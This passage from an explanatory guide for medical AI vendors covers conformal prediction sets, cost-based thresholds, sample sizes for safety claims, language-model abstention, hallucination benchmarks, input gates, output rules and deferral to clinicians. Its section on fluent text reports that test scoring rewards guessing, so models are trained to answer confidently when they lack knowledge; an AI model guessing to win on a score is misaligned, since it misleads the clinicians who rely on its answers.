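4. lists, for each new photograph, every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 0.20

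If the tool gives a new lesion a 55% chance of being an ordinary mole, 30% melanoma, 10% a harmless keratosis and 5% another cancer, the set is {mole, melanoma}. If it gives another lesion a 93% chance of being a mole, the set is {mole}.

With n held-out cases and an accepted error rate α, the vendor orders the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 photographs and an error rate of 10%, that position is 100 × 0.9, or 90. The method works because a new photograph that resembles the 99 old ones is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. In 90 of the 100 ranks, its score is no higher than the 90th smallest old score, so the set contains the true diagnosis.

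The exact guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≤ 1 − α + 1 / (n + 1)

With 99 cases, the probability is between 90% and 91%. The upper limit assumes that no two scores are tied. The guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model produces larger sets. Better calibration does not necessarily shrink them. Huang and Razavian found that recalibrated networks did not produce smaller sets.

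The same procedure gives ranges for measurements. If a program measures the width of a heart chamber, the vendor can record its error on each of 99 scans and take the 90th smallest. If that error is 4 mm, the program can report each new measurement with a range of plus or minus 4 mm.

### Limits of the guarantee

Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a patient whose prediction set at the 95% level contains diseases B and D, and write that the patient has one of the two with 95% probability. This goes further than the guarantee, which holds on average over many patients and not for any particular one. The sets may be right nearly every time for some kinds of patients and only half the time for others.

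Prediction sets can have high average coverage and still fail completely for a small group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine sets that are always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%, which gives 90% coverage. If 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, the sets could leave out melanoma for all 20 and still have 98% coverage.

A milder version of this happens with real images. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the method on photographs of seven skin conditions. Coverage was on target overall, but too high for ordinary moles and too low for every other condition, including melanoma. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports a similar problem in hospital records, where several clinically important groups had lower coverage than patients overall.

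The vendor can fix this by finding a separate threshold for each group or diagnosis, but it then needs enough cases of each. To get 99 melanomas from practices where 2% of lesions are melanomas, it would need about 5,000 lesions. The sets also tend to grow, by an amount that depends on the method. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports that, in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, one correction matched the coverage of a leading alternative with ranges up to 35% narrower for some patient groups.

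The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find cancer in tissue slides from three clinics and then tested them on slides from two others. Coverage fell below its target. It also fell when they kept the original clinics but changed the proportion of cancerous images. Recalculating the threshold on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. A vendor would have to do this for each new clinic, and experts would have to label the images.

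Conformal prediction's guarantee holds however few calibration cases there are, but only on average over many possible sets of those cases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) criticises the small-sample claim for this reason. A hospital usually calibrates a product once and then uses it on thousands of patients, so an unlucky set affects them all.

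In Kladny and colleagues' test on images of nine types of colon tissue, 19% of calibrations with 10 cases gave coverage below 85%, although the target was 90%. With 10 cases, the threshold is the largest of the 10 scores, so coverage is below 85% only if all 10 scores fall in the lowest 85% of possible scores. The probability of this is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, which is close to the observed rate. With 99 cases, the probability drops to about 6%, and with 200 they saw no such shortfalls. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps the true coverage between 88% and 92%.

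Even correct coverage may not help a doctor. If the only possible answers are "benign" and "malignant", a set containing both doesn't narrow the diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a product could reach 90% coverage by giving one correct answer in 80% of cases, both answers in 10% and one wrong answer in 10%. It could also reach 90% by giving both answers in 90% of cases and one wrong answer in 10%. A vendor that advertises its coverage should therefore also report how many diagnoses the sets contain and how often they include both harmless and dangerous ones.

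### From probabilities to costs

Neither a probability nor a prediction set shows how bad a mistake would be. Missing a melanoma can kill a patient, whereas an unnecessary referral usually takes a few hours and causes some worry.

Net benefit takes this difference into account. It starts from the probability t at which a doctor would act:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

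A doctor who refers patients with a 5% chance of melanoma accepts 19 unnecessary referrals for each melanoma found, so each false alarm counts as 1/19 of a melanoma. Suppose the skin-lesion tool raises an alarm at 5% and, as in the first example, finds 18 melanomas with 147 false alarms per 1,000 lesions. Its net benefit is 18 − 147/19, or about 10 melanomas per 1,000 lesions. Referring nobody scores 0, and referring everybody scores 20 − 980/19, or about −32. For a doctor with that threshold, the tool is therefore better than either.

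Bench applies a similar idea to each prediction by restating the probability of atrial fibrillation as an expected cost in dollars. A false alarm costs $690 for further tests and a doctor's visit. A missed case costs between $1,123 and $2,471, depending on the patient's risk of stroke. If the probability is p, the expected costs, apart from the fixed cost of screening, are

- (1 − p) × $690 for treating the recording as abnormal
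- p × the cost of a missed case for treating it as normal

At a probability of 30%, treating the recording as abnormal has an expected cost of $483. Treating it as normal has an expected cost of $337 for a patient with a low risk of stroke and $741 for one with a high risk. The high-risk patient should therefore have further tests, but the low-risk patient should not. The expected costs of the two choices are equal at a probability of 38% for the low-risk patient and 22% for the high-risk one.

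Bench also tested whether expected cost is a better guide than low confidence to which predictions to discard. Averaged over different shares of recordings kept, discarding the predictions with the highest expected cost lowered the cost of the rest by 3.5 to 13.2% on clean recordings. The gain was largest when a missed case was assigned the highest cost. Much of the gain came from better alarm thresholds, since it shrank to 1.5 to 5.5% when both methods used a threshold of 50%. On noisy recordings, the change in cost ranged from a 0.5% increase to a 12.9% reduction.

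These costs come from what Bench calls a toy model. The model assigns the cost of a full year's stroke risk to every missed 25-second recording, although a later recording might catch the same patient's condition, and it treats repeat measurements as free. A hospital could not use the dollar figures, but it could put its own costs into the formula. A vendor that displays an expected cost should state the assumptions behind it, because hospitals and patients may weigh the harms differently.

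### Testing actions instead of diagnoses

A prediction set can contain the true diagnosis and still lead to the wrong action. For example, if a patient has melanoma and the set is {mole, melanoma}, the patient may die if the product recommends routine follow-up.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, measure how often a product recommends a harmful action for a patient with a serious condition. They extend an existing method that chooses a prediction set and an action together, balancing the chance that the set is right against the worst loss the action might cause. They add a penalty for harmful actions, which grows with the predicted probability of a serious condition, and test the resulting policies on separate data.

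They tried this on chest X-rays that were normal or showed COVID-19, another viral pneumonia or a cloudy area in the lung. The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing, and a serious error meant taking no action on an abnormal X-ray. The table gives averages over ten ways of dividing the calibration data:

| | Existing method | With the penalty | Always a safe action |
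|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors, as a share of abnormal X-rays | 4.68% | 0.54% | 0% |
| Average loss | 0.391 | 1.181 | 2.935 |
| Average number of diagnoses in the set | 1.02 | 1.73 | None given |

The new method made serious errors almost nine times less often, but its average loss tripled. A clinician had set the loss for each combination of diagnosis and action, such as 10 for taking no action on COVID-19 and 6 for testing a healthy person. The extra loss came from unnecessary or less suitable actions for other patients. The sets also became less specific, containing an average of 1.73 of the four diagnoses. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the clinician's losses, which nobody has checked against real patients' outcomes.

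The results on skin photographs were less favourable. The penalty reduced serious errors from 1.84% to 0.66%, but a rule that always chose a safe action made none and had a lower average loss (1.249 against 1.530). The prediction sets contained an average of six of the eight possible diagnoses. A vendor with such results should ask why a clinic needs the tool. Vendors should always compare a complicated method with a simple rule, such as "refer everyone", before advertising it.

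Li and Yu also certify a safety claim when statistical tests support both the coverage and the serious error rate. If the evidence is too weak, they report the measured results without a guarantee, and they make no claims about subgroups that fail the test. For both the chest and the skin images, they certified that fewer than 5% of serious cases would receive a harmful action, but they could not certify a 1% limit for either.

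For the skin images, the 5% claim also passed for melanoma, but not for squamous-cell carcinoma, a less common cancer in the data. The selected policy made no serious errors in the 42 cases of that cancer, but 42 cases were too few to support the claim.

### How many cases a safety claim needs

Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, as for Pieces Technologies' error rate, gives the highest true rate p that is still compatible with no errors in n cases at 95% confidence:

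p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a product makes no errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 6.9%. A product that gives the wrong action to one in 15 patients with this cancer could therefore pass all 42 cases by luck. The result doesn't support a claim that the error rate is under 5%, even before any correction.

With no errors, the number of cases that a claim needs is again about 3 / p. The exact numbers are:

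| Claimed rate of serious errors | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 |

Only patients with the serious condition count towards these totals. If 2% of lesions are melanomas, the vendor of the skin-lesion tool would need about 15,000 lesions to find 299 melanomas. The vendor could therefore describe the same evidence as "15,000 tests" or "299 melanomas", and the second gives a buyer a much better idea of its strength.

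Li and Yu's own upper limit for squamous-cell carcinoma is 21.6%, far above 6.9%, because they tried many policies. They tested 336 candidates, with four tests for each: one for coverage and three for serious errors, covering all the serious cases, melanoma alone and squamous-cell carcinoma alone. That makes 1,344 tests. If each one had a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad policy, dozens of bad policies could pass by luck. They therefore divided the 5% by 1,344, which gives 0.0000372, and used that in the formula:

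1 − 0.0000372^(1/42) = 0.216

On the chest X-rays, the selected policy made 2 serious errors in 366 cases, or about 0.5%. This would not support a claim of under 1% even without the correction for choosing among 2,394 candidate policies, because the true rate could still be about 1.7% at 95% confidence. The correction raised that upper limit to 4.69%. Certifying a rate under 1% with the correction would have required 1,233 serious cases without an error.

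A vendor can reduce the correction by choosing one version of its product on part of the data and testing only that version on the rest. For the chest X-rays, this would have reduced the number of cases needed from 1,233 to 459, still more than the 366 available. The single policy selected in advance also made 4 errors instead of 2. Collecting more serious cases avoids this trade-off, but for a rare cancer it may take years. Until then, the vendor can state that the product made no serious errors in 42 cases and that the true rate of such errors could be as high as 6.9%, or higher if the vendor tried several versions on the same patients.

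## Getting a language model to say it does not know

Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic for bladder infections, would suit a 78-year-old woman with kidney disease. The drug reaches the bladder through the kidneys, so the answer depends on how well her kidneys work, which the doctor has not said. A careful colleague would ask about her kidney function, but a language model may answer yes as confidently as if it had her test results.

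### Why fluent text hides doubt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. When writing a cut-off for kidney function, the model might give "45" a probability of 40%, "30" 35% and "60" 25%. If it picks "45", the doctor sees only that number, not the probabilities. The sentence would be just as fluent with a wrong number, because the model has learned how medical sentences usually run.

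The usual way of scoring models makes this worse. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* cites a widely read paper concluding that developers train their models to guess as long as tests reward only accuracy.

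A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − k × (1 − p)

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses k points for a wrong one, and scores 0 for saying "I don't know". If its answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9 points, when it is more than 90% sure. A vendor would want a much higher penalty for getting a chemotherapy dose wrong than for an error in a list of common side effects.

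### Five sources of a warning signal

#### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest method is to tell the model to give a probability with each answer. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But the stated probability is generated text, and it may not match the probabilities the model calculated while generating the answer.

The vendor can check and recalibrate these numbers, as it would the skin-lesion tool's scores. But if the model rates nearly every answer at 90%, recalibration can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

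#### Token probabilities

The vendor can also read the model's probabilities directly, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated them. This works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a sentence of 20 tokens at 95% each has a probability of only 36%, even if every word is right. Vendors can average over the tokens instead, but the average can be high even when the token that matters has a low probability. If 19 tokens have a probability of 99% and the dose has a probability of 30%, the geometric mean is 93%.

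Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. "Twice daily" and "every 12 hours" mean the same thing, but the model splits probability between them. It may also split probability between cut-offs of 45 and 30 because published cut-offs for the drug differ, which a doctor would want to know, or because it has learned little about the drug.

Some suppliers withhold the numbers altogether. For this reason, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study, *Knowing When to Abstain*.

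#### Comparing several answers

A vendor without access to token probabilities can submit the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the exact words would count every rephrasing as a disagreement, so a second program groups the answers by meaning. The vendor then calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

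Here p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers advise against nitrofurantoin, the entropy is 0. If seven advise against it, two recommend it and one recommends a lower dose, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten answers differ, the entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30.

Generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one, grouping them adds to the cost, and the doctor may have to wait longer. A model can also make the same mistake every time, so in the nitrofurantoin case all ten answers might assume healthy kidneys. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* makes this objection, noting that repeated questioning measures a model's confidence in itself and that even the best model may be confidently wrong.

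#### A checking model

A separate model can read the question and the answer and estimate whether the answer is right. The vendor can use another company's language model, which roughly doubles the cost, or train a small program on answers that clinicians have first labeled right or wrong.

When one language model checks another trained on much the same text, the two may share a mistake, and the checker will then approve it. Trained checkers also have trouble with unfamiliar material. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested nine ways of estimating confidence on questions about medical images, and those trained on everyday photographs transferred poorly. A hospital also needs its own labelled cases to certify a limit on the error rate among accepted answers, so a vendor cannot do all this work once and ship the result.

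#### Tying statements to sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, the product searches a library of documents, such as guidelines, and gives the relevant passages to the model. The vendor can require a citation for every statement, have a second program check whether the cited passage supports it, and remove or mark the statements that fail. A search that finds nothing relevant is itself a warning. The vendor has to keep the library current and pay for a check on every statement.

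This method gives the doctor more useful information than the other four, because the doctor can read the passage. But a passage can support a statement and still concern a different kind of patient, as when Watson for Oncology cited a study of a drug that did not suit the patient's stage of cancer. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) raises the further risk that several models given the same misleading source will all make the same error, and that their agreement will look like confirmation.

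Retrieval may also improve accuracy more than safety. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on 200 radiology questions for which a radiologist had marked the answer options that were high-risk, unsafe or contrary to the evidence. It scored accuracy and safety separately under six conditions, some with retrieval from the reference site Radiopaedia. A vendor that adds retrieval should count dangerous answers as well as wrong ones.

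### From a signal to an abstention

Abstention means the product gives no output for a case and usually passes the case to a person. The answer rate is the share of cases for which the product gives an output. A vendor sets a threshold on one of the signals above, and a stricter threshold lowers the answer rate.

A stricter threshold can make a product look safer even when its signal is no better. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) adds an abstention step to small language models that choose among exam answers. The method runs the model many times with random parts of the network switched off, averages and calibrates the resulting probabilities, and withholds answers with low confidence. In tests on a different exam from the one used for training, the added step cut a model's rate of confident errors on questions about serious conditions from about 21% to nearly zero.

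But the method did not make the model better at ranking its answers from most to least likely to be right, and temperature scaling matched its calibration with less computation. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from lowering the model's confidence and having it answer fewer questions. That may still be useful in a clinic. A vendor that advertises fewer confident errors should first compare its method with temperature scaling, and report the share of questions the model answered alongside the errors.

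Hossain and colleagues also ran a small comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that writes free text, and found that simple agreement between repeated answers did not make it safe.

### Questions with the key fact removed

Machcha and colleagues tested whether models abstain when a question leaves out something they need. They took multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank, and made four versions of each:

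- the original question
- the original with an added option to abstain, in a random position
- the question with key details removed
- the question with key details removed and the option to abstain

Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose which details to remove. People who reviewed a sample of the altered questions rated the importance of the missing details at an average of 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 3, and judged abstaining to be the right response in 77.55% of cases.

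When a model abstained on these questions, the reviewers agreed with it 71.43% of the time. But it abstained in only 13.16% of the cases in which they thought it should. The smallest counts that produce all three percentages are:

| | Reviewers would abstain | Reviewers would answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model abstained | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Model answered | 33 | 9 | 42 |
| Total | 38 | 11 | 49 |

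The figures give little support to Machcha and colleagues' conclusion that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. Reviewers would have abstained on 78% of the questions, so about 78% of random abstentions would have been right, slightly more than the model's 5 of 7 (71%). The model abstained on 2 of the 11 questions it should have answered (18%) and on 5 of the 38 it should not have (13%), so there is no sign that it abstained more often when it should have. With so few cases, the true share of needed abstentions it makes could be anywhere from about 4% to 28%. Even at 28%, it would still answer most of the questions it should not.

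The larger comparison, across many models, is more useful to a vendor. Adding an option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty, measured by the size of conformal prediction sets, much more than removing the key details did. Larger models, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step made little difference, and switching on the "thinking" mode of Qwen models slightly reduced abstentions. The study included models such as GPT-4.1, which are now well out of date, and current ones may do better. Its questions were also multiple-choice, unlike those a doctor would ask.

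A vendor can easily copy the design by taking questions its product answers well, deleting one fact the answer depends on, such as the patient's kidney function, and counting how often the product abstains. It should also run the complete questions, because a product that always abstained would pass on the incomplete ones.

### RadLE 2.0

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests diagnosis from medical images. The second version, released in 2026, scores each diagnosis together with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and accepts "I don't know" as an answer. A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

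The lab gave 200 cases, each worth up to 10 points, to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. According to The Decoder, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The radiologists earned less than half the points available, so these cases are much harder than their ordinary work, and the gap may be different on routine scans.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to the radiologists', but another model led on the main score. To see how this can happen, suppose one model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. It scores 1,200 − 800, or 400. A second model gets 100 right and 20 wrong and abstains on the other 80, so it scores 1,000 − 200, or 800. The second model makes a quarter as many mistakes but leaves 80 cases for a radiologist to read.

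Several of the real models would have scored much better by abstaining more often. The problem was most obvious in models with downloadable weights and those trained specifically for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence. A vendor therefore can't assume that a "medical" model is more cautious.

All 16 models are older than the best ones now on sale, and accuracy is rising quickly. On the first version of the test, in September 2025, the best model was right in about 30% of cases, compared with 83% for radiologists. Within three months, Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken trainee radiologists. Abstention rates have not risen as steadily. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved the rate of false answers from its Muse Spark 1.1 model, mainly because the model declined to answer more often, and that xAI's Grok 4.5 gave more false answers than its predecessor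 despite its greater knowledge.

### How often current general models guess

Most vendors build on a general model from another company, so their products inherit its tendency to guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with AA-Omniscience, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes as a set of 3,000 factual questions on many subjects that models answer in their own words. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

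The figures for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, and the others from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October:

| Model | Developer | Guesses when it lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
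| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The rate does not show how often a model is wrong overall, because that also depends on how much it knows:

share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

In November, only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose that one model answers 80% of the questions in some field correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 50% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first is wrong on about 12% of all questions and the second on 2%, but the second leaves 48% unanswered. The first might be better for a product that drafts answers for a specialist to check, but the second is probably better for one that a tired junior doctor consults at night.

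AA-Omniscience is not a medical test, so a model that abstains readily on history or law might still guess about drug doses. Every question has an answer the model could have known, so the test does not measure whether a model notices when a doctor has left out the patient's kidney function. It also tests the model alone, without the vendor's instructions, document library or checks, any of which could change the result.

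A vendor can use hallucination rates to decide which models to try first and how much checking to budget for. If the base model guesses on more than half of what it does not know, the vendor should plan for strong outside checks, including fixed rules around the model. The vendor also needs to revisit the choice at each upgrade. Carbon is newer and more capable than Argon, but it has the higher hallucination rate (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). A hospital whose vendor moved from Argon to Carbon might get better answers to most questions and more made-up answers to the rest.

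### Disclaimers and specific doubts

Once a product has detected uncertainty, it still has to express that uncertainty in words a doctor can use. Here are three invented answers to the question about nitrofurantoin. The eGFR is a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter.

| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Yes. Give 100 mg modified-release twice daily for three days. |
| Specific doubt | This depends on her latest eGFR, which is missing. British guidance advises against nitrofurantoin below 45, except for short courses against resistant bacteria between 30 and 44. At 45 or above, the usual course is 100 mg modified-release twice daily for three days. |
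| Blanket disclaimer | Yes. Give 100 mg modified-release twice daily for three days. AI can make mistakes, so always use your clinical judgement. |

The doctor learns from the second answer which result to look up and what to do with it. The third answer is as risky as the first. Its warning is true, but the doctor already knew it, and it would apply equally to an answer about the normal range for potassium.

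A warning helps a doctor find errors only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose that a product gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. If every answer carries the same disclaimer, the doctor still faces a 10% chance that any given answer is wrong. If a specific warning instead appears on 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, an answer with the warning has a 40% chance of being wrong (60 of 150), and one without it has a chance of about 5% (40 of 850). The doctor can then check the 150 answers with warnings first.

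The vendor's lawyers may want the disclaimer anyway. It can go on the login page, where it does not distract from warnings about a particular patient.

Doctors can come to ignore specific warnings too. If a product asks for the patient's weight, allergies and kidney function before every answer, they will soon type anything to get past the questions. The vendor can find out which details matter by running the same question with different values, such as an eGFR of 25, 40 and 70. The product should ask for the eGFR only if the correct recommendation changes with it.

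## Building limits into the product

Suppose a doctor photographs a mole on a 70-year-old man's back and sends the picture to the skin-lesion tool. The software can stop the case at several points. An input gate checks the photograph and the patient's details, and a second check tests whether the photograph is unlike those in the training data. The network then calculates a score, and fixed rules block any result the vendor has forbidden. If the score is too uncertain, the tool abstains and leaves the doctor to assess the mole. Limits on action determine what the software may do without the doctor's approval, such as booking an appointment with a dermatologist.

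The vendor's hazard list shows which of these limits the product needs. Each limit prevents some errors but creates work, because someone has to handle every case the tool stops.

### The input gate

The gate runs before the model. For the skin-lesion tool, it checks that the patient's age, the body site and the camera match the intended use, and measures the image's blur and brightness. For a risk score, it checks that the necessary blood test results are present, recent and plausible. A potassium level of 45, for example, is probably 4.5 with the decimal point missing.

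Some products fill in a missing test result with an average value, which can make a very ill new patient look average. Withholding the score is often safer. For example, a software check could hide the Epic Sepsis Model's unreliable first-hour scores until a blood count is available.

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness. The FDA authorised it in 2018. It needs four photographs and gives no grade if they are too poor. According to Digital Diagnostics' *AI diagnostic system accuracy holds up to industry standards*, the device could analyse the images of 96.1% of patients in its main trial. Veeva's *A multi-center study to evaluate performance of an automated device* reports that the operators had four hours of training, which covered how to get a better image after an "insufficient quality" message.

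The device gave far fewer results in a German diabetes clinic that did not use drops to widen patients' pupils. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, compared it with eye doctors' examinations of 1,716 patients. IDx-DR rejected the images of 438 patients (25.5%), and another 133 had no images or an incomplete set. The paper's percentages imply these counts for retinopathy that was more than mild, the usual level for referral:

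| | Patients | More than mild retinopathy | Caught by IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1,145 | 183 | 165 |
| No result | 571 | 130 | 0 |
| Total | 1,716 | 313 | 165 |

The device's sensitivity was 90.2% among patients with a result and 52.7% among all patients. Both figures are correct, but a vendor that published only the first would hide how often the device returned no result. Patients without a result were also more likely to have the disease (23% against 16%). A clinic that treated "no result" as "all clear" would have missed 130 patients who had it.

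Poschkamp and colleagues also ran RetCAD, a rival product that marks poor images but still scores them. They calculated what would happen if the clinic referred everyone with a positive result or no result:

| | IDx-DR | RetCAD | RetCAD with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients referred | 900 | 369 | 766 |
| Severe cases not referred | 2 | 13 | 2 |

At its usual threshold, RetCAD referred far fewer patients than IDx-DR but missed more cases of severe disease. At a lower threshold, it missed as few severe cases as IDx-DR and still referred fewer patients. A strict gate is therefore only one way to avoid misses, and a vendor should compare it with lowering the threshold. The comparison somewhat favors RetCAD, because the researchers chose the lower threshold using the same patients they tested it on. They also used RetCAD's scores for poor images, although RetCAD recommends referral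 in those cases.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A sharp, well-lit photograph of a rash can pass the image-quality check even though the vendor trained the tool only on moles and skin cancers. The tool has to divide its probability among the diagnoses it was trained on, so it might rate the rash as 95% likely to be an ordinary mole. High confidence therefore doesn't prove that the training data included anything similar.

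One kind of detector directly compares each new photograph with the training photographs. The network turns every photograph into a list of numbers, and the vendor stores the lists for the training photographs. The detector measures how far a new photograph's list is from the nearest stored ones. The vendor might set the limit on that distance so that 99% of ordinary photographs pass.

Even a good detector of this kind raises many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 photographs are unfamiliar. If the detector catches 40 of them and flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 140 flags, of which only 29% are correct. The message should therefore say that the photograph is unusual and ask the doctor to check it, without suggesting that the patient is ill.

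Another approach is to train the model to estimate how much evidence it has for each answer. Li and Zhou (2026), in *ClinNet*, did this for a program that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. They report that its uncertainty estimates flagged unfamiliar images and possible misdiagnoses, but this is a single study of one task. Vendors should test any detector on the inputs they expect to cause errors, such as toenails, scalps, rashes and photographs from unlisted phones.

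These detectors do not catch every error. A pale melanoma can look so much like the harmless moles in the training data that it easily passes the detector. The network may also score a mole correctly when the photo comes from an unfamiliar camera.

### Hand-written output rules

An output rule is ordinary code that checks a finished result against fixed limits. It works the same way however the model reached its answer. For a language model that answers questions about antibiotics, the vendor might write these rules:

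- Block any dose above the maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function.
- Block any drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, and related drugs.
- Give no dose of nitrofurantoin unless the record contains a recent eGFR.

A rule that limits drug doses has to check the daily total as well as each dose. One gram of paracetamol is a normal dose for an adult, but one gram every four hours adds up to 6 grams a day, above the usual maximum of 4. Allergy rules also have to classify amoxicillin as a penicillin. Rules are easiest to apply when the model fills in separate fields for the drug, dose, unit and frequency, and the software builds the sentence from them. If the code does not recognise a drug's name, it should block the answer.

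When a rule blocks an answer, the product can withhold it or have the model try again. In *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026) tested retries on a small language model, using invented clinical scenarios. Their checker looked for known reasons not to give a drug and for breaches of preset physiological limits, and the model had up to three more attempts. The checker could catch only the problems in its catalogue, and physicians still found physiologically impossible statements in about 9.8% of the answers.

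The researchers preferred to train the model itself to avoid unsafe advice, which cut the rate to 5.1%. But when they ran the checker on the retrained model's answers, 13.6% still triggered at least one alert, so better training did not make the rules redundant. The model was much smaller than the best current ones and the researchers used no real patients' records, so the percentages may not apply to products now on sale.

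### Abstaining on doubtful cases

Suppose that the skin-lesion tool gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong. The vendor ranks the cases by how doubtful the tool's answers are and passes the most doubtful ones to clinicians. The numbers are invented:

| Cases passed on | Answer rate | Errors among answered cases | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80 | 8% |
| 200 | 80% | 30 | 3.75% |
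| 400 | 60% | 15 | 2.5% |

Referring the 200 most doubtful cases to clinicians removes 50 errors, but the tool would have got the other 150 cases right. If the vendor chose 200 cases at random, they would contain only about 16 errors and the error rate would stay at 8%. Referring the next 200 most doubtful cases removes just 15 more errors, so clinicians review about 13 cases for each error removed, compared with 4 in the first group.

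The 3.75% error rate covers only the tool's own answers. If clinicians get 20 of the 200 difficult cases wrong, 50 of the 1,000 patients, or 5%, get a wrong answer. If clinicians get 50 wrong, abstaining has prevented no errors.

#### Setting the threshold from costs

The vendor can choose the threshold by comparing the harm of a miss with the cost of a referral. Suppose the tool is about to clear a mole that has a probability p of being a melanoma. A miss costs M, a referral costs R, and referral catches a share s of the melanomas that the tool would have missed. The referral is worthwhile when

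p × s × M > R, or p > R / (s × M)

If clinicians judge a miss to be as bad as 25 referrals, and referral catches 80% of the melanomas, the threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 25), or 5%. The tool should refer any mole whose probability of melanoma is above that. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, and the vendor should check the threshold on new cases.

A referral also helps only if the patient goes. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that a relatively high share of patients with positive LumineticsCore results missed their eye appointments. Digital Diagnostics reports on its website that 30.3% of people referred after an AI eye exam followed up at a university's eye institute, compared with 11.5% after an exam read remotely by specialists.

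If only 30% of the skin patients attended, s would fall from 0.8 to 0.24 and the threshold would rise to about 17%. The sensible response would be to improve referral, for example by having a second doctor look at the mole during the same visit.

### Learning when to defer to a clinician

A threshold based only on the model's uncertainty can send a case to a clinician who is even less likely to get it right. Learned deferral uses past cases to estimate where clinicians do better than the model, and sends new cases of that kind to them.

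The best-known example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023. CoDoC is a small program that a vendor or hospital can add to an existing diagnostic model, even a secret one, because it uses only the model's score. To train it, the researchers need the score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past case. At each score z, CoDoC estimates

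advantage(z) = λ × (extra share of ill patients that clinicians get right) + (1 − λ) × (extra share of healthy patients that clinicians get right)

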